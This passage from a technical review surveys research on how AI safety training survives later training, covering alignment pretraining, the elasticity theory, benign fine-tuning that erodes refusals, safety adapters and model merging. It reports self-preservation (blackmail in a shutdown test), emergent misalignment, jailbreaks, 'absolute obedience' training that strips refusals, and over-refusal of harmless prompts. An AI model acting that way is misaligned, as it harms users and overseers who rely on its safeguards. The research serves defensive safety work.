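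Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, even on the 1,503 questions that had no matching documents. On those questions, the ordinary core chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, the filtered core 22%, and the core with good examples 6%. Memorised answers therefore cannot explain the whole effect, although both sets of questions concern similar risks.

### What remained after identical post-training

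Post-training consisted of 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It also changed the ordinary core, so the fairest measure of retention is the gap between the ordinary core and the core with good examples. This gap was 35.5 points before post-training. Afterwards it was 21.7 points without a system prompt, 28.6 with "You are an AI assistant", and 24.2 with the longer prompt. Between 61% and 81% of the effect therefore remained, depending on the prompt. The prompt closest in wording to the original test gave the 81% figure.

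Post-training made the core trained on good examples slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the content of the safety examples in post-training, which covered misuse, such as toxic requests, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI.

Surprisingly, after post-training, the core trained on text about harmful AI chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary core. Early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to suppress. Cores trained on the harmful examples only in midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it, did not show this improvement. They still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time after post-training when tested without a system prompt.

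Good examples can also be added late in training. Tice and colleagues trained one core on them only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic documents. After post-training, this core chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for the core trained on good examples throughout, though it was trained on only about one eleventh as much synthetic text. A developer could therefore add such documents to an existing core instead of starting again. However, the rate did not change steadily with timing, since adding them only during midtraining gave 24.2%.

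The average score on seven general tests fell from 49% to 45% when the good examples were included throughout, and to 47% when they were added late. The benefit persisted after harmless fine-tuning. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and did not include reinforcement learning in the post-training.

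### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that tendencies from pretraining may outlast later training because language models are elastic, meaning that further training pulls them back towards their pretrained behaviour. They first posted the argument in June 2024 and published it at a conference in 2025.

The argument begins with the equivalence of prediction and compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store the text using that model, so the training loss on a dataset also measures how well the model compresses it.

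The next premise is that a model of limited size cannot fit every dataset perfectly. It fits the combined data as closely as it can, with each dataset weighted in proportion to its size.

The pretraining corpus (D₁) is also far larger than the alignment data (D₂), the examples that teach safe behaviour. With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 1 billion of alignment data, the ratio k = |D₁| / |D₂| would be 10,000. D₃ denotes the data for a later fine-tuning.

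Ji and colleagues then ask what happens when D₃ grows but remains much smaller than D₂. The model fits both older datasets less well, but not equally. Up to a constant factor,

rate of damage to the fit on D₂ ≈ k × rate of damage to the fit on D₁

The model therefore loses its alignment long before it loses what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end. The stiff spring barely stretches, and the soft one stretches much more. A larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring.

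The weakest step is treating all three datasets as one mixture. In practice, the model is trained on them in sequence, and the most recent data may have more influence than their volume suggests. The proof also assumes that patterns in the data follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common patterns and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main limitation. The result is also about how well a model predicts each dataset, which is only indirectly related to how often it refuses harmful requests.

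### Resistance and rebound

The theory predicts that a pretrained model will resist alignment and that an aligned model will rebound when someone trains it in the opposite direction. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved three versions of each during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets.

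The difference varied widely. In one comparison the losses were 0.2268 backwards and 0.3229 forwards, and in another they were 0.1719 and 0.1721. A lower loss might also mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, which would be easier to copy even without any pull towards pretraining.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples began with better scores, but their scores fell faster, and they ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which the team interprets as the model approaching its pretrained state. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

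Rebound grew stronger with size in models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also grew as pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens in TinyLlama, a small model. If these trends continued in much larger models, alignment would become harder to preserve as models improved, but these experiments cover only a small range.

### Later tests of elasticity

In April 2026, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tested in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* whether harmless fine-tuning moves a model towards its pretrained state. They fine-tuned an aligned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on different fifths of a set of 15,000 harmless instructions. They measured the difference between two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

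Training on the examples that pushed hardest on the weights left the model at a distance of 0.14 from the pretrained version and 0.25 from the aligned one. Training on examples with a moderate push left it at 0.18 and 0.17. A Llama model showed the same pattern. This supports the idea that models are pulled back towards pretraining, but the pull depended on the choice of examples, which dataset sizes alone do not predict. Many of the high-push examples called for very short answers where the aligned model would have written long ones, so this difference in format may explain part of the effect. The examples' push correlated modestly with the direction back to the pretrained weights (0.18 to 0.41), and only in the final layer.

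Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation of rebound. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force at each step of supervised fine-tuning is

F = −S·C₊ + (1 − S)·C₋

Here S is the probability that the model gives a safe answer. C₊ measures how concentrated its safe answers are on the same few words, and C₋ does the same for unsafe answers. The first term dominates when S is near 1 and the force pushes safety down, while the second term pushes it up when S is near 0. The size of the pretraining corpus does not appear in the formula.

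Huang and colleagues tested this on models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Rebound occurred in both directions. Safe models quickly lost their safety when trained on unsafe answers, and models trained to misbehave quickly recovered when trained on harmless ones. The team also varied the safety examples, from refusals that followed one fixed template to refusals in many styles. Models trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when the later training data were ordinary instructions. Developers can act on this by writing refusals in many ways.

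Another result fits poorly with elasticity. The team trained models to be safe, reversed the training until their safety scores matched the starting point, and then repeated the safety training. Models with more safety training in the first round relearned it faster. If they had returned to their pretrained state, the length of the first round would have made no difference. Likewise, a model that had learned to misbehave and then appeared repaired could return to misbehaving after a few steps of bad training.

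### Documents against examples in larger models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a few examples can outweigh millions of tokens of documents, so a dataset's influence does not depend mainly on its size. Their models assigned ship crews to trading runs in an invented world. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules for sharing out work fairly, and others on documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew.

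The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters. After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, it received general instruction training and then a LoRA adapter trained on 8,192 example assignments. In every example, the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then replaced 164 examples (2%) with ones that favoured price over the charter, and the rate fell to 13%. In the opposite experiment, making 2% of the examples favour the charter reduced how often the model chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. Because the change ran in both directions, a return to pretrained behaviour cannot fully explain it.

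In conversation, the two charter models described and endorsed the charter about equally, although one of them mostly ignored it when assigning crews. An operator who only asked the models about their rules would not have noticed the difference.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that the later examples leave out. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses. The examples alone taught these five fully. On the other two clauses, the model followed the charter 53% of the time with earlier training on the charter documents and 19% without it. In a test with invented programming rules, fine-tuning on half the rules made models use the other half less.

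The post-training method also affected the result. The team added the task vector from charter midtraining to an already post-trained Gemma model. After supervised fine-tuning, this model followed the charter 34 points more often than a control. When the team instead used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the advantage shrank to 8 points. Most of these experiments used a single training run in one simple setting.

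OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini. The model was trained on 340 million tokens about either well-behaved or harmful AI, then trained to reason through mathematics and coding problems. On the original two-choice questions, the documents about well-behaved AI still helped, though less than in the smaller cores. In more realistic conversations, models trained on either kind of document were about equally well aligned, and sometimes better aligned than a model trained on neither. Perhaps exposure to the subject matters more than which choice the AI in the documents makes. On agentic tasks, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the test does not show how the two would work together.

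Anthropic obtained better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants the model to have, and on stories about well-behaved AI. They tested the models in an invented scenario where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted the scenario. In a test on smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. That reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents described, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct solutions, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

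Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original blackmail mostly to a gap in post-training. Claude 4's safety training consisted largely of conversations, with few examples of tool use. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AI behaves. Unlike elasticity, this mechanism does not require later training to undo anything. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in a related test when the scenario gave the AI a different name. An operator who renames the assistant may therefore weaken a disposition that training has tied to the name.

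Teaching safe behaviour after pretraining can work well if the examples are good. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the test, but this cut misalignment only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, misalignment fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user on an ethical dilemma matched the best of these results with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour even on subjects the training did not cover, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure.

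Training on documents can also improve the results of fine-tuning on examples. Anthropic trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents about its intended behaviour before fine-tuning it on examples. This worked better than fine-tuning alone at every amount tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

### What is known at frontier scale

The most direct evidence from frontier models comes from Anthropic, which has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Its models' alignment scores improved, but the company changed other parts of its safety training at the same time, so it is unclear how much the documents contributed. Kutasov and colleagues ran their controlled experiments mainly on small and mid-sized Claude models and say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

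The findings on when to start safety training come from models with 1.7 billion parameters, and the findings on how much of its effect survives post-training come from models with 6.9 billion. The experiments on resistance and rebound used models of up to 13 billion. Frontier models are larger, so a buyer of one cannot assume that its safety training lasts longer because the developer began it in pretraining. The developer would have to fine-tune that model on ordinary customer data, with a small share of conflicting examples, and measure how much of the safe behaviour remains.

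## Adding task adapters and safety adapters

A task adapter leaves the core's weights frozen but changes the calculations that produce its refusals, so it can weaken those refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the new training data contained nothing harmful. The cleaning wholesaler's adapter, trained only on a catalogue and past orders, could therefore make the assistant more willing to explain how to make chlorine gas.

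### How much harmless training erodes refusals

In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 harmless instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 3% of harmful requests without using a standard refusal phrase. With the adapter, that share rose to 87%. GPT-4 also rated the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the average rose from 1.06 to 2.25. Full compliance would score near 5, so many of the answers without a refusal phrase probably gave little help.

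Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, used the same model and data but found that the model gave unsafe answers to only 23.7% of harmful requests, up from zero. They trained for one pass instead of five, tested different requests, and used a classifier to judge the answers. These differences make it hard to compare how much safety eroded in each study.

More recent measurements vary widely even within one study. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned five models on four routine tasks, with 9,000 examples for each. The attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) rose by 7.7 percentage points on average. Training Qwen3-1.7B to label film reviews as positive or negative raised it from 28.6% to 53.3%, while training GLM-4-9B to sort news stories by topic lowered it from 23.1% to 20.2%. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and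 colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics, and the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.4% to 8.8%.

Tests in English can miss the safety damage from fine-tuning. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found, across three model families, that models could keep refusing harmful requests when both the fine-tuning and the test were in English, yet comply far more often when either was in another language. Changes in general ability were a poor warning sign because they were largely independent of changes in safety.

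Models that take spoken input have the same weakness. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on harmless audio raised the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) from single digits to as much as 87%. The 87% figure comes from audio chosen with a proximity filter, so training on an ordinary collection of recordings may raise the rate less.

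*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed reasons why harmless data affects refusals. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights, so that a small change can undo it. Another proposed reason is elasticity, a pull back towards pretraining. Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that if ordinary prompts activate the weights that refusals depend on, training on those prompts will change those weights too.

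Benign fine-tuning seems to weaken a model's tendency to refuse more than its ability to recognise harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can still detect harmfulness from a model's activations after the model has become less likely to refuse.

### Correcting the adapter after training

Safe LoRA, the method that Hsu and colleagues propose, changes a finished adapter without any further training. It needs two versions of the core, one from before safety training and one from after. For each layer, it computes

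V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where Vᵀ is V with rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ measures the overall size of V. Multiplying the adapter's update ΔW by C turns it towards the directions that safety training changed. The method compares CΔW with ΔW and replaces the update only in layers where the two point in sufficiently different directions. Hsu and colleagues assume that these are the layers where the adapter conflicts most with safety training.

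On the Alpaca adapter, Safe LoRA cut the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase from 87% to 7%. Conversation quality rose from 5.1 to 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 10. In a test with dialogue summaries, the method changed about 11% of the adapter's layers and kept the gain in summary quality.

The formula also rescales the update, which makes another result harder to interpret. Hsu and colleagues trained an adapter on 100 harmful examples and corrected every layer. The corrected model scored almost exactly the same as the original on conversation quality, harmfulness and refusals. The scores would look the same if the correction had shrunk the whole adapter to almost nothing. That would be good for a malicious adapter but not for a useful one, so it matters which layers are corrected.

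Safe LoRA did less well when Li and colleagues tested it, reducing unsafe answers after Alpaca training from 23.7% to 15.7%. They describe it as sensitive to its settings. It also needs a version of the original core without safety training, which either the developer has released or the operator makes. *CSULoRA* (2026) removes the need to choose a threshold. It splits the update into parts according to their overlap with the estimated safety directions, then calculates the corrected adapter in one step.

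### Constraining the adapter during training

SaLoRA, which Li and colleagues designed, prevents the adapter from writing to certain directions in the first place. They ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the core and recorded each layer's output. They then found the 32 directions in which this output was strongest and collected them as the columns of a matrix U. For an input x, the layer with its adapter computes

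output = W′x + C·B·A·x, where C = I − UUᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any input unchanged, so C removes the part of the adapter's output that lies along the columns of U. Suppose a layer has only two output directions and safety depends on the first. If the adapter would add (0.3, 0.5), C changes this to (0, 0.5). C stays fixed while training adjusts A and B.

SaLoRA also starts A and B from values suited to the task instead of starting B at zero. W′ is the original matrix minus the adapter's initial contribution, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. SaLoRA averaged 62.9% on eight commonsense tests with these starting values, compared with 59.2% for plain LoRA. It learned its tasks less well than LoRA when it didn't use them.

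The table shows the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests before and after training on Alpaca, with adapters of rank 16.

| Core | Before fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

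The test somewhat favours SaLoRA. Li and colleagues used 70% of AdvBench, a public collection of requests, to calculate C and tested on the remaining 30%, so the test requests closely resemble the ones that defined the protected directions.

Zhang and colleagues' method, GuardSpace, restricts what the adapter reads instead of what it writes. They ran 520 harmful prompts through the core and recorded the inputs X to each layer. The null space of these prompts consists of the input directions that none of them use. A matrix P keeps only the part of an input that lies in the null space, and the layer computes

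output = (W′ + B·A·P)x

For any recorded harmful input, Px is zero, so the adapter adds nothing and the core responds as before. In practice, a large enough sample of text activates every direction at least slightly, so an implementation has to treat very weak directions as unused. GuardSpace also initializes the adapter from the parts of the core's weights that matter least for harmful prompts.

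After training on harmless mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 2.8% of test requests with GuardSpace and 8.8% with plain LoRA. An earlier method, AsFT, had a slightly lower rate of 2.4%, but the model learned less mathematics. GuardSpace's advantage was much larger when 10% of the training examples were harmful, with a rate of 3.6% against 14.4% for AsFT and 56.0% for LoRA. Without P, GuardSpace's rate rose to 52.0%, so nearly all the protection came from the null space. The protection also depended on having enough harmful prompts. The rate was 24.8% with 120 prompts and levelled off at 4–6% with more than about 220.

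Both methods leave the safety property in the core and try to keep the adapter from disturbing it. An operator who unloads the adapter and restores the original weights gets the core's refusals back in full. But the constraint covers only the adapter trained under it, so an ordinary adapter stacked on top can still damage the safety property.

Two GuardSpace adapters with the same P should be compatible in this respect, because their combined effect on a recorded harmful input, (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)Px, is still zero. The same reasoning applies to two SaLoRA adapters with the same C. Neither paper reports testing this, and the algebra doesn't cover harmful prompts unlike those in the sample.

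### Putting safety in an adapter of its own

Instead of protecting the core's refusals, a developer can train a separate adapter to refuse. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies, with no general data. On Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 18.3% of the time without the adapter and 0.45% with it, while the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 54.5% to 53.5%. Training all the weights on the same data also stopped nearly all jailbreaks, but the knowledge score fell to 9.3%, and models trained this way often refused harmless requests. On Mistral-7B, the adapter lowered the knowledge score by about 6%.

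Mou and colleagues also added safety training in three rounds, each covering new kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreak success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 10.8% after the first round to 5.8% after the second and 1.5% after the third. So safety adapters can build on earlier safety training, but the experiment included no task adapters.

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, leave the core's internal calculations alone. Their adapter is a small network that runs beside the core and reads its activations. The two networks each score every possible next token, and the system mixes the scores:

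mixed scores = λ · core's scores + (1 − λ) · adapter's scores

A second small network classifies the request. If it labels the request safe, λ is 1 and the core alone produces the answer. Otherwise, λ is lower, and at zero the adapter's scores determine the answer. The two networks together add less than 2% to the computation.

The Apple researchers used Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training. With λ set to zero for unsafe requests, the share of safe responses on a jailbreak test rose from 15% to 74%, while an ordinary safety LoRA reached 66%. Conversation quality fell from 7.07 to 6.89 out of 10, and to 6.37 with the LoRA.

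*CLEAR* (2026) applies a similar idea to a LoRA adapter inside the core. A small network called a gate reads the core's activations on the prompt and gives a risk score g between 0 and 1. Each adapted layer then computes

h′ = (W + g·ΔW)h

where h is the layer's input and ΔW is the safety adapter's update. At g = 0 the core works as if the adapter were absent, and at g = 1 the adapter has its full effect. The gate and adapter train together on about 260,000 safe and unsafe prompts, but the adapter learns its replies only from the unsafe ones.

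On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gated adapter cut successful attacks on the HarmBench test from 32.3% to 0.5%. An ordinary safety LoRA, which is always on, cut them to zero but lowered the score on school mathematics from 75.1% to 66.7%, while the gated version scored 73.5%. The gated adapter refused 4.8% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 2.8% for the core and 6.4% for the ordinary LoRA. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the gated adapter refused more of these prompts than the ordinary one, 9.6% compared with 4.4%.

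The gate scores the prompt once, before the model starts its answer, and uses that score throughout. If an unsafe prompt gets a low score, the adapter has almost no effect on the answer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gate separated safe from unsafe prompts much better in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The tests covered single requests, not long conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually.

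### When the safety adapter is missing

Without its safety adapter, a system is only as safe as the core alone.

| Safety adapter | Core | Measure (lower is safer) | Without adapter | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Successful jailbreaks on WildJailbreak | 40.1% | 7.8% |
| Krishna and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | StrongREJECT harm score | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| *CLEAR* | Llama-3-8B | Successful attacks on HarmBench | 32.3% | 0.5% |

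The three measures differ, so the figures can be compared only within each row. Llama-3-8B has its own safety training, and in another test it still refused 88.5% of the clearly unsafe prompts without the adapter. Zephyr has little safety training of its own. A developer who keeps refusals in the core and uses the adapter to strengthen them will lose less when the adapter file is missing.

The operator may also not notice that the safety adapter is missing. If the wholesaler's task adapter fails to load, the assistant gets product names wrong and somebody complains. A good safety adapter hardly changes ordinary answers, so users are unlikely to notice its absence. The operator would need to check at start-up that the adapter has loaded, or regularly test the assistant with harmful requests.

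### Why near-orthogonal weights are weak evidence

Mou and colleagues attribute their safety adapter's small side effects to its geometry. For each of the core's weight matrices, they compared the eight input directions to which the matrix responds most strongly with the corresponding eight for the adapter's update. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones. The largest overlap was typically below 0.1 for the LoRA adapter and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that the adapter puts safety in a nearly orthogonal subspace, where it doesn't interfere with the core's abilities.

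The measurement compares the safety adapter only with the core, so it doesn't show whether such an adapter would also survive stacking with another adapter. Mou and colleagues trained adapters for finance and code, which overlapped more with the core, but they tested each one separately.

Low overlap is also easy to get. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that size, the largest overlap between two random sets of eight directions is typically about 0.04. A value below 0.1 therefore shows that the adapter avoids the core's strongest directions, but nearly any unrelated update would avoid them too.

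Two adapters that read perpendicular directions can still cancel each other out if they change the same signal. Suppose the safety adapter responds to signs of danger by adding 2 to a signal that leads to refusal, and a task adapter responds to the format of an order by subtracting 2 from that signal. A dangerous request in the format of an order triggers both, and the signal doesn't change. Even if the adapters produce separate signals, later layers can combine them.

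Researchers also disagree about whether safety occupies a separate subspace. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a paper on how fragile alignment is under harmless fine-tuning, cites a 2025 case study by Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues titled *Safety subspaces are not distinct*.

### Direct tests of stacking

Few experiments have run a safety adapter and a task adapter on the same core. Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, combined them on Llama-2-7B-Chat as

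W + (1 − λ)·ΔW(task) + λ·ΔW(safety)

The safety adapter was trained on 10 to 30 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The "task" adapter was trained on 30 instructions that told the model to be absolutely obedient, a known way to remove refusals. GPT-4 rated the answers, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received the worst rating.

| Weight of safety adapter (λ) | Weight of task adapter | Harmfulness rate |
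|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 44.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 44.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 32.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0% |

The sudden drop between 0.3 and 0.4 means a small change in scaling can determine whether the safety adapter works. At 0.4, the model also refused harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, so Gudipudi and colleagues described 0.3 as the more balanced setting, even though a third of the answers at 0.3 were still highly harmful.

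The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the safety adapter, because each increase in that adapter's weight also weakened the task adapter, which caused the harm. It did not test the task adapter alone at a weight of 0.6. The obedience data are also a poor substitute for a real task. General knowledge held up with the safety adapter at 0.4, but the experiment did not test whether the safety adapter would damage a useful skill, such as answering questions from a catalogue.

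Wang and colleagues tested stacking on real tasks. They made a less safe copy of each model and trained a LoRA adapter to bring its behaviour back to that of the original. They kept the adapter only in layers that responded more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text. They then added it to models already fine-tuned for a task, so the result was

core + task update + α · safety update

with a separate α for each selected layer. The safety update stayed fixed, but each new task required a short round of training on a few safety examples to set the values of α.

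Across all five models and four tasks, this lowered the attack success rate by 11.5 points on average and left task accuracy nearly unchanged. The table shows results for the film-review task, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Core | Original model | After task training | With safety adapter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 49.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 53.3% | 38.8% |
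| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 27.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 43.7% | 40.4% |

The adapter made GLM-4-9B safer than the original model but recovered only about half of the safety that Llama-3-8B had lost. On the other three tasks, it lowered Llama-3-8B's rate by 2.8 to 7.7 points. An operator therefore can't assume that a safety adapter will work equally well on a different core, even one made for that core.

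This is the best evidence that a safety adapter can work alongside a task update. However, Wang and colleagues adjusted α for each task, so the results do not show what happens when an operator loads two finished adapters together without that adjustment. The results also cover only one task update at a time, on tasks with short, fixed answers. A customer-service adapter trained on long, obliging replies might conflict more with refusals.

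An alternative to stacking adapters is to train a single adapter on safety and then on a task. *LoRI* (2025) tried this after merged adapters had fallen short on safety. Plain LoRA lost much of its safety training, especially after about 170,000 examples of language-understanding tasks. A variant that leaves 90% of the entries in the adapter's B matrix at zero kept the most safety training, because the two stages mostly adjusted different entries. However, it learned the new tasks less well.

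### Language adapters

A company that sells in several countries might want one safety adapter on the core and a separate adapter for each language. There appear to be no published tests of this combination. The nearest evidence comes from *Safety Kernel* (2026), which trains a LoRA adapter on a small set of neurons that matter for safety in six languages. The adapter also reduced successful attacks in five languages that were not used to choose the neurons (Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian).

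In that experiment, only the safety adapter changed how the core handled each language. A Vietnamese language adapter would change how the core represents Vietnamese text, including the features the safety adapter uses to detect harmful requests. Harmless training in another language can weaken refusals that look intact in English, so the company would have to load both adapters and test them with harmful requests in Vietnamese.

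## Merging models and what survives it

An operator can unload an adapter that weakens a model's refusals. A merge can't be undone this way because it combines the source models into one set of weights, and someone who downloads the result may not know which models were used. How much of a safety property survives depends largely on which of the source models had it.

### What the arithmetic predicts

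Call the models that go into a merge its parents. If they share a core, most merging methods produce

θ(merged) = θ(core) + a₁τ₁ + a₂τ₂ + …

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the parents' task vectors, measured from the core, and a₁ and a₂ are coefficients that the person doing the merge chooses. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, add a mask that sets some entries of each task vector to zero, so that the formula also covers methods such as TIES and DARE.

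Let v be the change that safety training makes to the weights. Write s₀ for the share of v in the core, and s₁, s₂ and so on for the share that each task vector adds. A core with the full safety training has s₀ = 1. A task vector has s = 0 if it leaves the safety change alone, s = 1 if it contains all of it, and a negative s if it undoes some of it. The merged model then contains

s(merged) = s₀ + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …

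No coefficient multiplies s₀, so a safety property in the shared core keeps its full weight however many models are merged, unless the task vectors erode it. If the core lacks the property but every parent carries it, its weight in the merged model is the sum of the coefficients, which is one in an average. If only one parent carries it, its weight is that parent's coefficient, such as one half in an equal merge of two models.

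### One weight, worked through

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and real changes to a weight are much smaller. Suppose one weight is 1.00 in the raw pretrained core, and safety training raises it to 1.10. The cleaning wholesaler merges a model tuned on its catalogue with one tuned on bookkeeping. Catalogue training does not change the weight, and bookkeeping training lowers it by 0.02. The percentages are the share of the safety change that remains.

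| Where the safety change sits | Vectors averaged (0.5 each) | Vectors added in full (1 each) |
|---|---|---|
| In the core, with both vectors measured from the aligned model | 1.09 (90%) | 1.08 (80%) |
| In both vectors, measured from the raw model | 1.09 (90%) | 1.18 (180%) |
| In the catalogue model's vector only | 1.04 (40%) | 1.08 (80%) |

The top two rows can describe the same pair of models. Both models had refusal training before the wholesaler tuned them, and the rows differ only in which weights the wholesaler subtracted to get the task vectors. This makes no difference in an average, because the coefficients add up to one, but it does with any other total. With a coefficient of 0.3 for each vector, measuring from the aligned model gives 1.094 and keeps 94% of the safety change, while measuring from the raw model gives 1.054 and keeps 54%. Refusals count as part of the core only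 if the task vectors are measured from the aligned model.

The 180% in the table does not mean extra safety. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) took the difference between the pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and added it back at more than full strength. At 1.8 times, the model's instruction-following score fell from 77.1% to 32.5%, and its score on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.8% to 2.4%. An operator who merges several aligned models by adding vectors measured from the raw core could overshoot in the same way.

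### Starting from a trained model

The starting model from which the parents are trained also matters. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned specialists in mathematics, coding, multilingual understanding, instruction following and safety, making one set from pretrained models and another from the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They averaged each set of five and divided the merged model's score in each area by the specialist's.

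| Model family and size | Specialists trained from the raw model | Specialists trained from the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.4% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.4% | 98.3% |

This fits the arithmetic, since an instruction-tuned core already has some of each skill and merging doesn't dilute it. He et al. suggest a further reason, that a longer shared training history keeps the specialists closer together in weight space.

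But the table overstates the benefit, because the percentages include what the starting model could do before any specialist training, and an instruction-tuned model starts higher. They are also averages over all five areas, so they do not show how much of the safety specialist's behaviour survived.

### Shared and unshared behaviour

The arithmetic describes weights, but a behaviour need not shrink in proportion to the weights that produce it. Zhou and Rodolà (2026) measured this mismatch in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, using LoRA adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Both kinds of adapter cause emergent misalignment, meaning that the models also misbehave on unrelated questions.

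The two kinds of adapter were therefore trained differently but share a broad misbehaviour. Zhou and Rodolà merged one of each, and separately merged a misaligned adapter with a benign one trained on an unrelated task. In every merge they scaled the partner to the same size as the original adapter. A language model judged the answers, and the table shows how much of the broad misbehaviour remained.

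| Partner's share of the merge | Linear prediction, benign partner | Benign partner, Qwen2.5-14B | Benign partner, Llama-3.1-8B | Misaligned partner, Qwen2.5-14B | Misaligned partner, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
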